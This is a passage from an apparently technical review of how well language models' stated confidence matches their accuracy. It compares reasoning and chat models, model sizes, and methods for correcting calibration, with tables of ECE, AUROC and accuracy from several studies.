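The two groups' accuracy differed by only 1.4 points, which can explain at most about 0.014 of the 0.113 difference in ECE. The rest comes from differences in confidence. Claude Haiku 3, with a slope of 0.996, gives a confidence of about 80% almost regardless of difficulty.

It is less clear that reasoning caused the better calibration, because these are different models, not one model with reasoning on and off. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the closest pair, but R1 often quoted figures from the life tables, and a model that has memorized the tables can calculate the probability it should state. Memorization can't be the full explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 rarely used such figures and was still well calibrated.

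The labels "reasoning" and "chat" are also doubtful. On the law-school problems, the two Claude models in the reasoning group scored 42% and 45%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled a chat model, scored 96.5%, about as high as the rest of the reasoning group. This suggests that Gemini 2.5 Flash used extended thinking and the Claude models did not. Regrouping the models by these scores still leaves a clear gap in ECE on LifeEval, 0.046 for reasoning models and 0.129 for chat models, though Claude Sonnet 3.7 would then be an example of good calibration without long reasoning.

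Another test held accuracy constant by giving the models finished answers, 52% of them right, and having them state only how likely each was to be correct. The reasoning group had a somewhat lower average ECE (0.15 against 0.20), but Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest ECE of all 11 models, at 0.45, because its stated confidence averaged 96%.

### Reasoning models decline fewer questions

A model can also express doubt by not answering. Zeng and colleagues found that on SimpleQA and FreshQA, a set of factual questions about a changing world, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined 2,492 questions, while the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined 76. The reasoning model also had the higher ECE on both sets, 0.702 against 0.623 on SimpleQA and 0.483 against 0.438 on FreshQA.

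Those ECE figures cover only the questions each model attempted, so the models were scored on different sets. Qwen2.5-32B had skipped many of the questions it was least likely to get right. On the questions both models attempted, their accuracy was nearly equal (17.4% and 17.5%), but ECE was 0.591 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.640 for R1-Distill. The reasoning model was therefore more overconfident by about 0.05. Skywork's ECE, at 0.600, was nearly back down to that of Qwen2.5-32B.

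The larger harm comes from the questions that only the reasoning model attempted, of which there were at least 2,416. It got 3.7% of them right, with an average confidence of about 75%, adding roughly 90 right answers and more than 2,300 wrong ones. An ECE limited to attempted questions doesn't reflect that Qwen2.5-32B avoided these errors by declining to answer. If declining counted as zero confidence, the questions it declined would add nothing to its calibration error.

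R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was built from a base model, so it may never have learned to decline questions. Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation on two reasoning models that other teams had built from instruction-tuned models. The reasoning models declined 43 and 78 questions, while their instruction-tuned counterparts declined 2,492 and 1,107. Reasoning training therefore seems to remove the habit of declining even from models that have it. It doesn't necessarily do so, however. The SimpleQA paper found that OpenAI's o1 declined more questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

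Reasoning models show a similar loss on unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that they declined these questions less often than the instruction-tuned models they came from, even in the subjects their reasoning training covered. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning chains but still gave definite final answers. A system prompt describing when not to answer helped both kinds of model. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also traced the loss to reasoning training, and found that models wrote chains at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones.

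The training reward probably explains much of this. If a developer rewards only correct final answers, a guess with a 3.7% chance of being right earns 0.037 on average and declining earns nothing, so the model always has a small incentive to answer. *TRAPSBench* concludes from its mixed results on videos that the effect of thinking depends on how developers trained the model, which fits this explanation.

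### Problems with many valid solutions

In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues asked models to find every conflict-free course timetable, or every subset of some numbers with a given sum. They measured success by recall, the share of all valid solutions a model found, and compared it with the model's stated confidence. On the timetables, models with short reasoning chains had an ECE above 0.78 in all three model families. OpenAI's o4-mini, which uses long chains, had an ECE below 0.10, but the ECE of the long-chain versions of Qwen and DeepSeek was still above 0.56.

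Higher accuracy can't explain all of the improvement in calibration here, because long reasoning generally raised recall and lowered confidence, and both changes reduce ECE. The Qwen3-8B comparison is the cleanest because it uses the same weights with thinking off and on.

The remaining overconfidence may be partly due to ambiguity, because a model's stated confidence in a list could refer to whether the listed solutions are correct rather than whether the list is complete. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B found only 21% of the valid subsets, but 86% of those it listed were correct. Its ECE of 0.683 implies an average confidence of about 0.90, close to that 86%. On the timetables, only 55% of its listed solutions were correct, and its implied confidence of 0.87 was too high on either reading.

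### Which tasks gain and which lose

Reasoning improves a model's confidence estimates most when the working can expose a mistake. A failed check in an algebra problem or a contradiction in a logic puzzle is evidence that the model's answer is wrong, and finding a second valid timetable shows that the first list was incomplete. These are the tasks where discrimination improved as well as accuracy, or where confidence fell as the model found more solutions.

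When a model lacks a fact, its reasoning chain shows no such sign. On SuperGPQA, which covers specialised knowledge from many fields, even DeepSeek-R1 had nearly the same AUROC as DeepSeek-V3 (0.657 against 0.645), despite a much lower ECE (0.160 against 0.427). On SimpleQA, where the 32-billion-parameter models answered only 5% to 7% of the questions correctly, the models have little knowledge to draw on, and their reasoning can easily end up supporting a guess.

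Yoon and colleagues' trivia control seems to contradict this. It compared the same two models, and the reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had a lower ECE than Qwen2.5-32B. Two differences between the studies probably explain the conflict. First, the models knew about 72% of the TriviaQA answers, so a rival answer that came up in the chain was often informative. Second, Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, while Yoon and colleagues asked for one of ten confidence classes. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a number directly, the difference in ECE between these two models nearly vanished.

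## How the effect changes with model size

Larger models are not reliably better calibrated than smaller ones. They are usually more accurate but also tend to be more confident, and either accuracy or confidence can grow faster with size. Whether reasoning helps larger models more depends on the task. On reasoning benchmarks, models of very different sizes gain about equally. On obscure facts, reasoning training made two small models more overconfident and one very large model less overconfident, but the large model was also trained differently.

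### Base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

The best evidence that size makes no difference to calibration comes from base models that answer directly. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between these models' accuracy and their calibration error, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A small base model gets fewer answers right, but its samples also agree less often, so its confidence is lower too.

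They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish how much data and computing power went into a model. Accuracy is a rough proxy because models of the same size can differ in accuracy if their training data differs. But the Qwen3 base models compared earlier, all from one family, also show no clear trend between 4 and 14 billion parameters.

The theory behind these experiments doesn't include model size. Size could still matter indirectly, because a very small model may be unable to predict what it will answer. This seemed to be true of the smallest Qwen2.5 model when it answered in sentences.

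For overconfident models, calibration error can be at most 1 − accuracy, a limit that falls as larger models make fewer mistakes. Apart from that limit, their calibration error had little relation to accuracy. Among underconfident models, calibration error tended to fall only as accuracy approached 100%, and the researchers are unsure whether that pattern is robust.

Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found larger base models to be better calibrated. But those studies used multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of a single token, such as "B", instead of agreement among free-form answers.

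### Two tests in which the larger Llama did worse

Instruction-tuned models can become less well calibrated as they grow. The table shows results from LifeEval, the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues. A difficulty slope near 1 means the model's confidence hardly changes with the question's difficulty.

| Model | Score (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE | Difficulty slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
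| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4 | 59.9 | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.5 | 72.0 | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8 | 63.6 | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 53.4 | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 59.8 | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| o3 | 54.2 | 54.1 | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 0.063 | 0.327 |

The larger Llama scored 5.1 points higher than the smaller one, but its average confidence was 12.1 points higher. Its confidence was too high overall, although it responded slightly more to difficulty than the smaller model's did.

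On science trivia and reading comprehension, all the models except the smaller Llama were underconfident. Michael and colleagues suggest that the smaller Llama differed because it has fewer parameters. The hard-easy effect offers a more specific explanation, since questions that are easy for the other models are still fairly hard for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Lacombe and colleagues found a similar pattern when models estimated climate scientists' confidence in their findings, rather than the models' confidence in their own answers. They measured bias as the average difference between the model's label and the experts', on a scale from 0 ("low") to 3 ("very high").

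| Family and sizes | Accuracy, smaller and larger model | Bias, smaller and larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 41.1%, 36.2% | −0.001, +0.444 |
| Gemma, 2B and 7B | 33.9%, 33.4% | +0.010, +0.305 |
| Mixtral, 8×7B and 8×22B | 35.9%, 38.1% | +0.303, +0.418 |

In all three families, the larger model overrated the scientists' certainty more than the smaller one did. The difference in average bias between the Llama models is too large to be chance. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of about one label, its average bias over 300 statements has a standard error of 0.06. The accuracy gap of 4.9 points is less certain because its standard error is about 4.

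A model with a bias near zero can still judge evidence poorly. Gemma 2B was nearly unbiased, so its errors mostly cancelled out, but it was right only a third of the time. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Size can't be the only cause of the bias, because Mistral 7B had a bias of +0.423, slightly above that of the largest Mixtral model.

### Stronger commercial models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their main models, so researchers can compare these models by capability but not by size. On LifeEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google sells as the lighter model, but was much better calibrated. This is the opposite of the Llama result.

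Michael and colleagues also noticed that the larger reasoning models gave finer-grained confidence values, while their smaller versions mostly gave multiples of 5%. Rounding to the nearest 5% explains little of the calibration error, because it moves each value by at most 2.5 percentage points and so can add at most 0.025 to the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 98.8% of the time and had an ECE of only 0.063.

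A model that is well calibrated on LifeEval can still be poorly calibrated elsewhere, as Claude Sonnet 4 was when it was overconfident about finished answers. Newer models can also be badly calibrated on hard questions, as GPT-5.4 was on logic puzzles and mathematics in Kale's test.

### Solved examples at three sizes

Zhang and colleagues write that larger models improve the trade-off between accuracy and calibration. In their results for LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, accuracy rises steadily with size, but calibration does not improve steadily. The table gives the results with four examples in the prompt.

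| Task | Accuracy at 7B, 13B and 30B | ECE at 7B, 13B and 30B |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 0.777, 0.775, 0.821 | 0.086, 0.103, 0.049 |
| CB | 0.691, 0.611, 0.814 | 0.202, 0.263, 0.192 |
| RTE | 0.653, 0.723, 0.748 | 0.091, 0.049, 0.048 |
| SST-2 | 0.917, 0.962, 0.964 | 0.108, 0.073, 0.112 |
| Strategy QA | 0.562, 0.618, 0.672 | 0.242, 0.188, 0.161 |
| Commonsense QA | 0.406, 0.562, 0.644 | 0.238, 0.310, 0.283 |
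| OpenBook QA | 0.454, 0.580, 0.648 | 0.130, 0.191, 0.206* |
| World Tree | 0.362, 0.492, 0.646 | 0.203, 0.284, 0.206 |
| Average | 0.603, 0.665, 0.745 | 0.163, 0.183, 0.157 |

*From the main results. The appendix repeats the Commonsense QA figures for this model, evidently by mistake.

The first example did not clearly harm calibration less in larger models. It raised ECE on all eight tasks for the 7B model, on seven for the 13B model and on six for the 30B model. The average increase was smaller for the 30B model (0.070) than for the other two (both 0.089), but only because of AGNews, where the 30B model was badly calibrated without examples. When AGNews is excluded, the average increase grows with model size, from 0.096 for the 7B model to 0.103 for the 13B model and 0.111 for the 30B model.

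Zhang and colleagues report that larger models had better accuracy and ECE on all four reasoning tasks except OpenBook QA. But in their figures, ECE falls steadily with model size only on Strategy QA. On Commonsense QA and World Tree, the smallest model had the lowest ECE.

Confidence rose with size on all four of these tasks. If the models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence on Commonsense QA was

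$$0.406 + 0.238 = 0.644 \;\text{ for 7B} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.644 + 0.283 = 0.927 \;\text{ for 30B}$$

Confidence rose by 0.283 and accuracy by only 0.238, so calibration got worse. On Strategy QA, by the same calculation, confidence rose by 0.029 and accuracy by 0.110, so calibration improved.

All three models gave a wrong answer to the question about the curious person who is blind and paralysed, but the larger models gave their answers higher probabilities: 0.505 for the 7B model, 0.868 for the 13B model and 0.972 for the 30B model. A user who checked every answer with a probability below 0.8 would have caught only the 7B model's mistake. A larger model makes fewer errors, but more of them can pass a fixed probability threshold.

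Without a bare-answer version of the reasoning tasks, these results can't show whether written reasoning harms larger models more.

### Does reasoning help larger models more?

Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models' advantage over their ordinary counterparts widens as models grow, and they expect slow thinking to become more useful for calibration as models improve. Slow thinking made a large difference at 32 billion parameters. When Qwen3 described its confidence only in words, turning thinking on lowered its Brier score on NonambigQA from 0.376 to 0.271, while accuracy barely changed (0.510 and 0.516).

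The evidence that this benefit grows with size is weaker, because it comes from one plot of relative changes in the Brier score on NonambigQA. A relative change can grow even when the absolute benefit stays the same. For example, a drop of 0.05 would be a 12.5% improvement for a small model that starts at 0.40, but a 16.7% improvement for a larger model that starts at 0.30. Accuracy also affects the Brier score, so it could explain part of the trend.

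Reasoning's effect on agreement confidence does not grow similarly with model size. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on competition mathematics, calibration error calculated from Nakkiran and colleagues' figures was lower with reasoning than with sentence answers by 0.391 at 4 billion parameters, 0.381 at 8 billion and 0.350 at 14 billion. In Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which covers a wider range of sizes, thinking lowered the AUROC of agreement by about 0.06 for both models.

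The effect of slow-thinking examples in the prompt also shows no clear trend with model size. In the test by Yeom and colleagues, Qwen-3-8B improved in ECE but not in AUROC, while the smaller Qwen-3-4B improved only in AUROC.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did better on facts than smaller reasoning models

*Thinking Out Loud* shows the sharpest contrast between model sizes. Zeng and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones at three sizes. The two smaller reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its output. DeepSeek-R1 itself has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The table shows how much each reasoning model differed from its ordinary counterpart. The first two columns of results are averages over AIME, GPQA Diamond, SuperGPQA and LiveBench.

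| Reasoning model and counterpart | ECE, reasoning benchmarks | AUROC, reasoning benchmarks | ECE, SimpleQA | ECE, FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.26 | +0.15 | +0.094 | +0.087 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.28 | +0.14 | +0.079 | +0.045 |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 | −0.32 | +0.11 | −0.191 | −0.057 |

On the reasoning benchmarks, the reasoning models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their counterparts at every size. The bigger models showed a slightly larger reduction in ECE and a slightly smaller gain in AUROC. On the factual questions, the two distilled models were worse calibrated than their counterparts, while DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3.

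Part of DeepSeek-R1's improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy. On the factual questions that both DeepSeek models attempted, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 34.6% and ECE fell from 0.496 to 0.317. If both models were overconfident throughout, higher accuracy accounts for 0.071 of the 0.179 drop in ECE, and a fall in average confidence from 0.771 to 0.663 accounts for the rest. In the same comparison for the 14B pair, average confidence rose from 0.723 to 0.797 while accuracy fell by two percentage points.

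DeepSeek-R1 was also less confident on questions that its counterpart declined to answer. Like the distilled models, it attempted most of them, and it got only 11.4% right. But its average confidence on them was about 49%, compared with about 74% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which got 2.4% right.

Zeng and colleagues interpret the contrast as a sign that larger models benefit more from reasoning training, but size is only one of several differences between the models. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, while the distilled models were trained to imitate 800,000 of its outputs. A small model that imitates how a large one recalls facts may learn to express confidence in facts it never stored. The study did not test this explanation, but such imitation would produce the same pattern even if size had no direct effect on calibration.

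Further reinforcement learning reduced calibration error more at 32B than at 14B. Skywork-OR1-32B, trained further on mathematics, had an ECE of 0.624 on SimpleQA, almost the same as Qwen2.5-32B's 0.623. DeepCoder-14B, which another team trained further on coding, only improved from the distilled model's 0.719 to 0.705, still well above Qwen2.5-14B's 0.625. The larger model may have been better able to recover its calibration, or mathematics may have been better training for it than coding. Separating the effect of size from that of training would require training every size the same way, such as by applying DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning directly to the 14B and 32B models.

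DeepSeek-R1's advantage on factual questions also depends on the prompt. When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence in a second turn, after the answer, DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551, while DeepSeek-V3's was 0.500. On FreshQA, the two models' ECEs were nearly equal, at 0.324 and 0.338.

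## Can lost calibration be restored?

Users can restore much of the lost calibration, so they can reduce the trade-off with accuracy. With enough labelled answers, a simple correction can bring ECE close to zero on some tasks. Discrimination is harder to recover, because adjusting a confidence score adds no information about which answers are wrong. The methods that clearly improve discrimination need token probabilities or further training.

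### Correcting scores with labelled data

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence with a single number. A model computes a raw score $z_j$ for each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a temperature T:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

The user runs the prompt on questions with known answers, picks the temperature T that gives the lowest average log loss, and applies it to all new questions. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. With two labels and a T of 2, for example, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The most likely label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

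Scaling-binning takes three steps:

1. Fit a function that turns the model's scores into better probabilities, using labelled answers.
2. Sort the fitted probabilities into bins, usually ten, with an equal number of answers in each.
3. Replace each new probability with the average for its bin.

If the fitted probabilities in one bin are 0.72, 0.75 and 0.78, every new answer that falls into that bin gets a confidence of 0.75.

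Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on LLaMA-2-7B. They fitted each correction in three ways: once on prompts without examples, separately for each number of examples, and separately for each fixed prompt. The table gives ECE for the last of these.

| Task | No correction, 1 and 8 examples | Temperature scaling, 1 and 8 examples | Scaling-binning, 1 and 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.223, 0.049 | 0.176, 0.043 | 0.004, 0.009 |
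| CB | 0.316, 0.210 | 0.217, 0.210 | 0.088, 0.069 |
| RTE | 0.110, 0.120 | 0.082, 0.097 | 0.086, 0.117 |
| AGNews | 0.057, 0.123 | 0.074, 0.080 | 0.019, 0.017 |

On SST-2 with one example, the lowest ECE was 0.176 with temperature scaling and 0.004 with scaling-binning. Zhang and colleagues write that scaling-binning reduces ECE below 0.1, which it did on SST-2 and AGNews but not consistently on CB or RTE. On RTE, temperature scaling did better than scaling-binning with three, four and eight examples, and barely better with one.

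Temperature scaling may have worked poorly because T moves every confidence in the same direction. If a model is underconfident on some answers and overconfident on others, a T that helps one group harms the other. The label bias that examples introduce could produce such a mixture. Zhang and colleagues suggest only that in-context learning might have different properties from ordinary supervised learning.

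The correction also has to match the prompt. On AGNews, a temperature fitted on prompts without examples made ECE worse for every prompt that contained examples. On SST-2 with one example, scaling-binning fitted on prompts without examples gave an ECE of 0.062 instead of 0.004. A user who changes the examples should refit the correction, which takes more labelled answers than a few-shot prompt does.

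These four tasks involved no written reasoning, so the tests don't cover the overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues found on reasoning tasks. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues corrected the answer-token probabilities of three Qwen3 models that they had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. One of their methods was isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. On a content-moderation dataset, it cut ECE by more than half for all three models. On a second moderation dataset, which they had not used for fitting, ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.016 for the largest model but only from 0.122 to 0.110 for the mid-sized one.

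### Why corrected scores may not expose errors

In the earlier worked example, the model was right on 75% of the answers it gave with 0.9 confidence and 65% of those it gave with 0.6, so a perfect correction would replace 0.9 with 0.75 and 0.6 with 0.65. ECE would fall from 0.11 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.218 to 0.204. AUROC would stay at 0.56, because the correction would not change the ranking of the answers. A user who checked the 40 less confident answers would still catch only 14 of the 29 errors.

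Binning can lower ECE while discarding useful information. Suppose 50 answers have a fitted confidence of 0.65 and 60% of them are right, and another 50 have a fitted confidence of 0.75 and 80% of them are right. The ECE is 0.05. If all 100 fall into one bin, each gets a confidence of 0.70, and 70% of them are right. ECE drops to 0, but the user can no longer tell the more reliable group from the less reliable one.

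Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of Yaldiz and colleagues' smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, from 0.122 to 0.048 on the first moderation dataset. The model's AUROC before the correction was only 0.567. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases, so it can create ties but can't move a decision above another that had higher confidence. The corrected confidence was close to the model's accuracy on average but was still a poor guide to which decisions were wrong.

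### Averaging over prompts and examples

A user can also run the same question through several prompts and combine the results. *On Task Performance and Model Calibration with Supervised and Self-Ensembled In-Context Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Flan-T5-large. The paper, an earlier version of the comparison of prompting with fine-tuning, varied the examples (20 sets), the wording (4 templates), or both (20 combinations).

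The most effective way to combine the results was to take the highest probability that any prompt gave each label, then rescale these values to sum to 1. For example, if one prompt gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the highest values are 0.9 and 0.4, which are rescaled to 0.69 and 0.31. A simple average would give 0.75 and 0.25.

The table shows the effect on in-context learning for two of the datasets, Manifestos (political texts) and Hate Speech. Macro-F1 measures classification performance, giving each label equal weight.

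| What varied | Manifestos, ECE and macro-F1 | Hate Speech, ECE and macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.476, 13.0 | 0.271, 40.1 |
| Examples | 0.415, 13.5 | 0.233, 40.0 |
| Wording | 0.268, 13.3 | 0.194, 41.0 |
| Both | 0.193, 11.2 | 0.160, 39.7 |

Varying both the templates and the examples lowered ECE the most, although classification performance got slightly worse. Using four templates improved calibration more than using 20 sets of examples, with a fifth of the compute. Majority voting barely changed ECE because it averaged outputs only from the prompts that produced the winning label, which left out the disagreement.

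Li and colleagues report an average 43% reduction in ECE across their learning methods. This probably overstates the improvement, because it compares the original result with the best of several ensembles. Taking the highest probabilities also flattens the distribution whenever the prompts disagree, which lowers an overconfident model's ECE even if the disagreement barely predicts which answers are wrong.

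### Asking again from one finished chain

Agreement among several complete chains is often a good signal that an answer is correct, but each chain takes as much computation as the first. In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proposed a check for reasoning models that needs less computation. After the model answers, their method returns to the end of the chain, adds "The final answer is", and has the model answer again. It then checks whether the two answers match and how probable the tokens of the second answer were.

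The method adds a summary of how the model's token probabilities changed over the original chain. A logistic regression fitted on labelled answers combines all of this into one score. The language model's weights don't change, and generating the extra answer takes only about 2% more time because it can reuse the computation from the chain.

On five mathematics benchmarks, the new score had an average AUROC of 0.894, against 0.878 for agreement among eight complete chains, which took 2.39 times as long as a single chain. Agreement was slightly better on two of the five. Combining the new score with the eight chains raised AUROC to 0.916. The combination can help with answers on which all eight chains agree, because agreement alone gives them all the same confidence. In Yu and colleagues' data, 243 of 7,485 unanimous answers were wrong.

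Asking again works surprisingly well. If a finished chain already implies its answer, the model should nearly always repeat it, but the two answers matched for 87.6% of the correct chains and only 24.7% of the incorrect ones. This may be because some chains stopped before reaching a conclusion. Qwen3-8B got about 72% of the MATH500 problems right in one of these tests, but at least 84% in Althoubi's experiment, even with thinking off. If chains did stop early, the method partly detects unfinished reasoning, which is useful but easier than finding a mistake in a complete solution.

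The main results are reported as AUROC, which measures discrimination rather than calibration. Logistic regression should give reasonably calibrated scores on questions like those used to fit it, but AUROC can't confirm this. The score still discriminated well on mathematics datasets left out of the fitting, with an average AUROC of 0.897, but results outside mathematics were mixed.

### A second pass over the reasoning

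Some remedies change only the prompt. Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain of thought and answer to a fresh copy of the same model, which rated its confidence in the answer. The copy could not change the answer, so any change in ECE came from confidence alone. They tried three instructions on o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

- Reconsider the confidence, with no hint that the reasoning might be wrong.
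- Look for flaws in the reasoning and in the earlier confidence rating.
- Look for flaws in the reasoning, without seeing the earlier rating.

On average across the three models, the neutral instruction slightly worsened ECE, while both requests for flaws improved it. The largest improvement was on SimpleQA, the hardest dataset. On StrategyQA, which was easier for the models, the last instruction slightly worsened ECE. This pattern would also appear if asking for flaws simply lowered confidence everywhere, since that helps most where models are most overconfident.

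The second pass had very different effects on individual models, which the averages don't show. It improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but harmed it for Claude, which had been the best calibrated of the three. The share of Claude's ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues could not explain why Claude responded differently, but suggest that the reason may lie in undisclosed details of the model. A user would therefore need to test a second pass on some labelled questions to find out whether it helps a particular model.

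### A record of past confidence in the prompt

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, gave models information about their earlier mistakes. Each model first answered 50 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and stated its confidence in each answer. With four options and a confidence of c, the score for each round was

$$30\log_2(4c) \;\text{ if right} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 30\log_2\frac{4(1-c)}{3} \;\text{ if wrong}$$

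An answer given with 90% confidence gained 55 points if it was right and lost 87 if it was wrong. At 99% confidence, it gained 60 or lost 187. The average score is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right.

The researchers then put a record of all 50 rounds before each new question and added "Let's think step by step." They tested four models on academic questions, trivia and GSM8K. The table gives the averages.

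| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| With the record | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| With a request for steps | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| With both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Fang and colleagues report that the full method lowered average ECE by 58%. On its own, the request for steps achieved four-fifths of that reduction, lowering ECE by 0.145 and raising accuracy by 0.143. If the models were overconfident in every bin, these changes mean that their average confidence hardly changed.

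Adding the record to the request for steps lowered ECE by a further 0.036 without raising accuracy, so it must have changed the models' confidence. But AUROC fell from 0.692 to 0.677. The record seems to have lowered the models' confidence overall without making it better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The record also requires an answer key for the 50 questions, so the method uses labelled data, although the questions can come from a different task.

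### Fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Training is another option for anyone who can change a model's weights. Yaldiz and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 500 labelled questions in two ways. They used fine-tuning to teach the models to give the right option immediately, and reinforcement learning to reward right answers given after reasoning. The table gives accuracy and ECE on Commonsense QA.

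| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5%, 0.299 | 77.0%, 0.210 | 80.5%, 0.168 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.6%, 0.074 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.3%, 0.060 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.7%, 0.244 | 81.8%, 0.170 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
| Reinforcement learning with a confidence correction | 73.7%, 0.160 | 79.2%, 0.129 | 82.4%, 0.106 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than fine-tuning did, but left the models much less well calibrated. It lowered ECE compared with no training, but by no more than it raised accuracy. For the smallest model, accuracy rose by 0.062 and ECE fell by 0.055.

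The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of training, because only the models trained with reinforcement learning reasoned before they answered. Written reasoning pushes answer-token probability towards 1 with or without such training. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models, at least 94% of the responses had an answer-token probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no moderately confident responses to reward. The researchers also used the test set to choose each model's best checkpoint, which probably inflates the results of all the trained models.

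Their correction changes the training goal for the answer token. Training pushes the answer's probability towards 1 when the answer is right, and pushes all the options towards equal probability when it is wrong. This improved discrimination as well as calibration. On the first moderation dataset, the smallest model's AUROC rose from 0.567 to 0.779.

The correction still has a bias towards overconfidence. If an answer has a chance a of being right and there are K options, the average target for its probability is

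$$a + \frac{1-a}{K}$$

With two options and a chance of 0.7, the target is 0.85. The researchers chose equal probabilities so that the answer token would still match the conclusion of the reasoning, but this choice sets the target above the true chance of being right. In their tests, recalibration after training usually removed some of the remaining error.

### Rewarding confidence before and after reasoning

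Reinforcement learning can instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) asked the model for its confidence twice in the same response, once before the reasoning and once after the answer. They argue that the two ratings should have different targets because the model has different information at each point.

Suppose a model samples ten responses to one question and eight are right. Before it reasons, it can't know which kind of response it will write, so the target is 0.8 for all ten. After it answers, the target is 1 for the eight right responses and 0 for the other two. Each rating p earns a reward of

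$$1 - (p - \text{target})^2$$

on top of the reward for a right answer. The squared penalty makes an honest estimate the best choice on average, whereas a reward for right answers alone gives the model no reason to state doubt.

The researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and scored the later rating. The table shows results on problems of the same kind.

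| Reward | 7B: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | 30B: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.789, 0.211, 0.502 | 0.833, 0.162, 0.528 |
| Also confidence after the answer | 0.786, 0.092, 0.753 | 0.826, 0.029, 0.807 |
| Also confidence before and after | 0.780, 0.028, 0.806 | 0.817, 0.022, 0.797 |

Both confidence rewards sharply reduced ECE and raised AUROC from near chance to at least 0.75, while lowering accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The second rating helped the smaller model substantially. For the larger model, rewarding only the later rating worked almost as well as rewarding both, so most of the gain came from rewarding accurate confidence at all.

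In another method from the same tests, the model was asked for its confidence only before the reasoning. On the 30B model, this method had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508, much like the constant model described earlier.

The case for two ratings is stronger on unfamiliar questions. On GPQA, the 30B model's ECE was 0.130 when training rewarded only the later rating and 0.025 when it rewarded both. Finlay and colleagues also trained versions with the two targets swapped, and these had a higher ECE on all three unfamiliar datasets at both model sizes. Calibration was still poor on SimpleQA, where the 30B model got 4.9% of answers right and had an ECE of 0.399. Its average confidence was therefore about 45% if it was overconfident throughout.

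### Reasoning only when confidence is low

If written reasoning inflates answer-token probability, one option is to skip it whenever a direct answer is good enough. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) had models answer directly first and reason only if their confidence fell below a threshold. They compared four confidence signals on seven datasets, using a tenth of the questions to choose a threshold that would keep accuracy within one point of what models achieved by always reasoning. The table shows the signal that avoided the most reasoning for each model.

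| Model | Best signal | Accuracy, always reasoning and with the threshold | Questions that still triggered reasoning | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Gap between the two most likely tokens | 79.9%, 79.1% | 68% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | Probability of "true" when asked about its answer | 83.8%, 82.8% | 74% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | Probability of "true" when asked about its answer | 79.1%, 78.4% | 91% | 7% |

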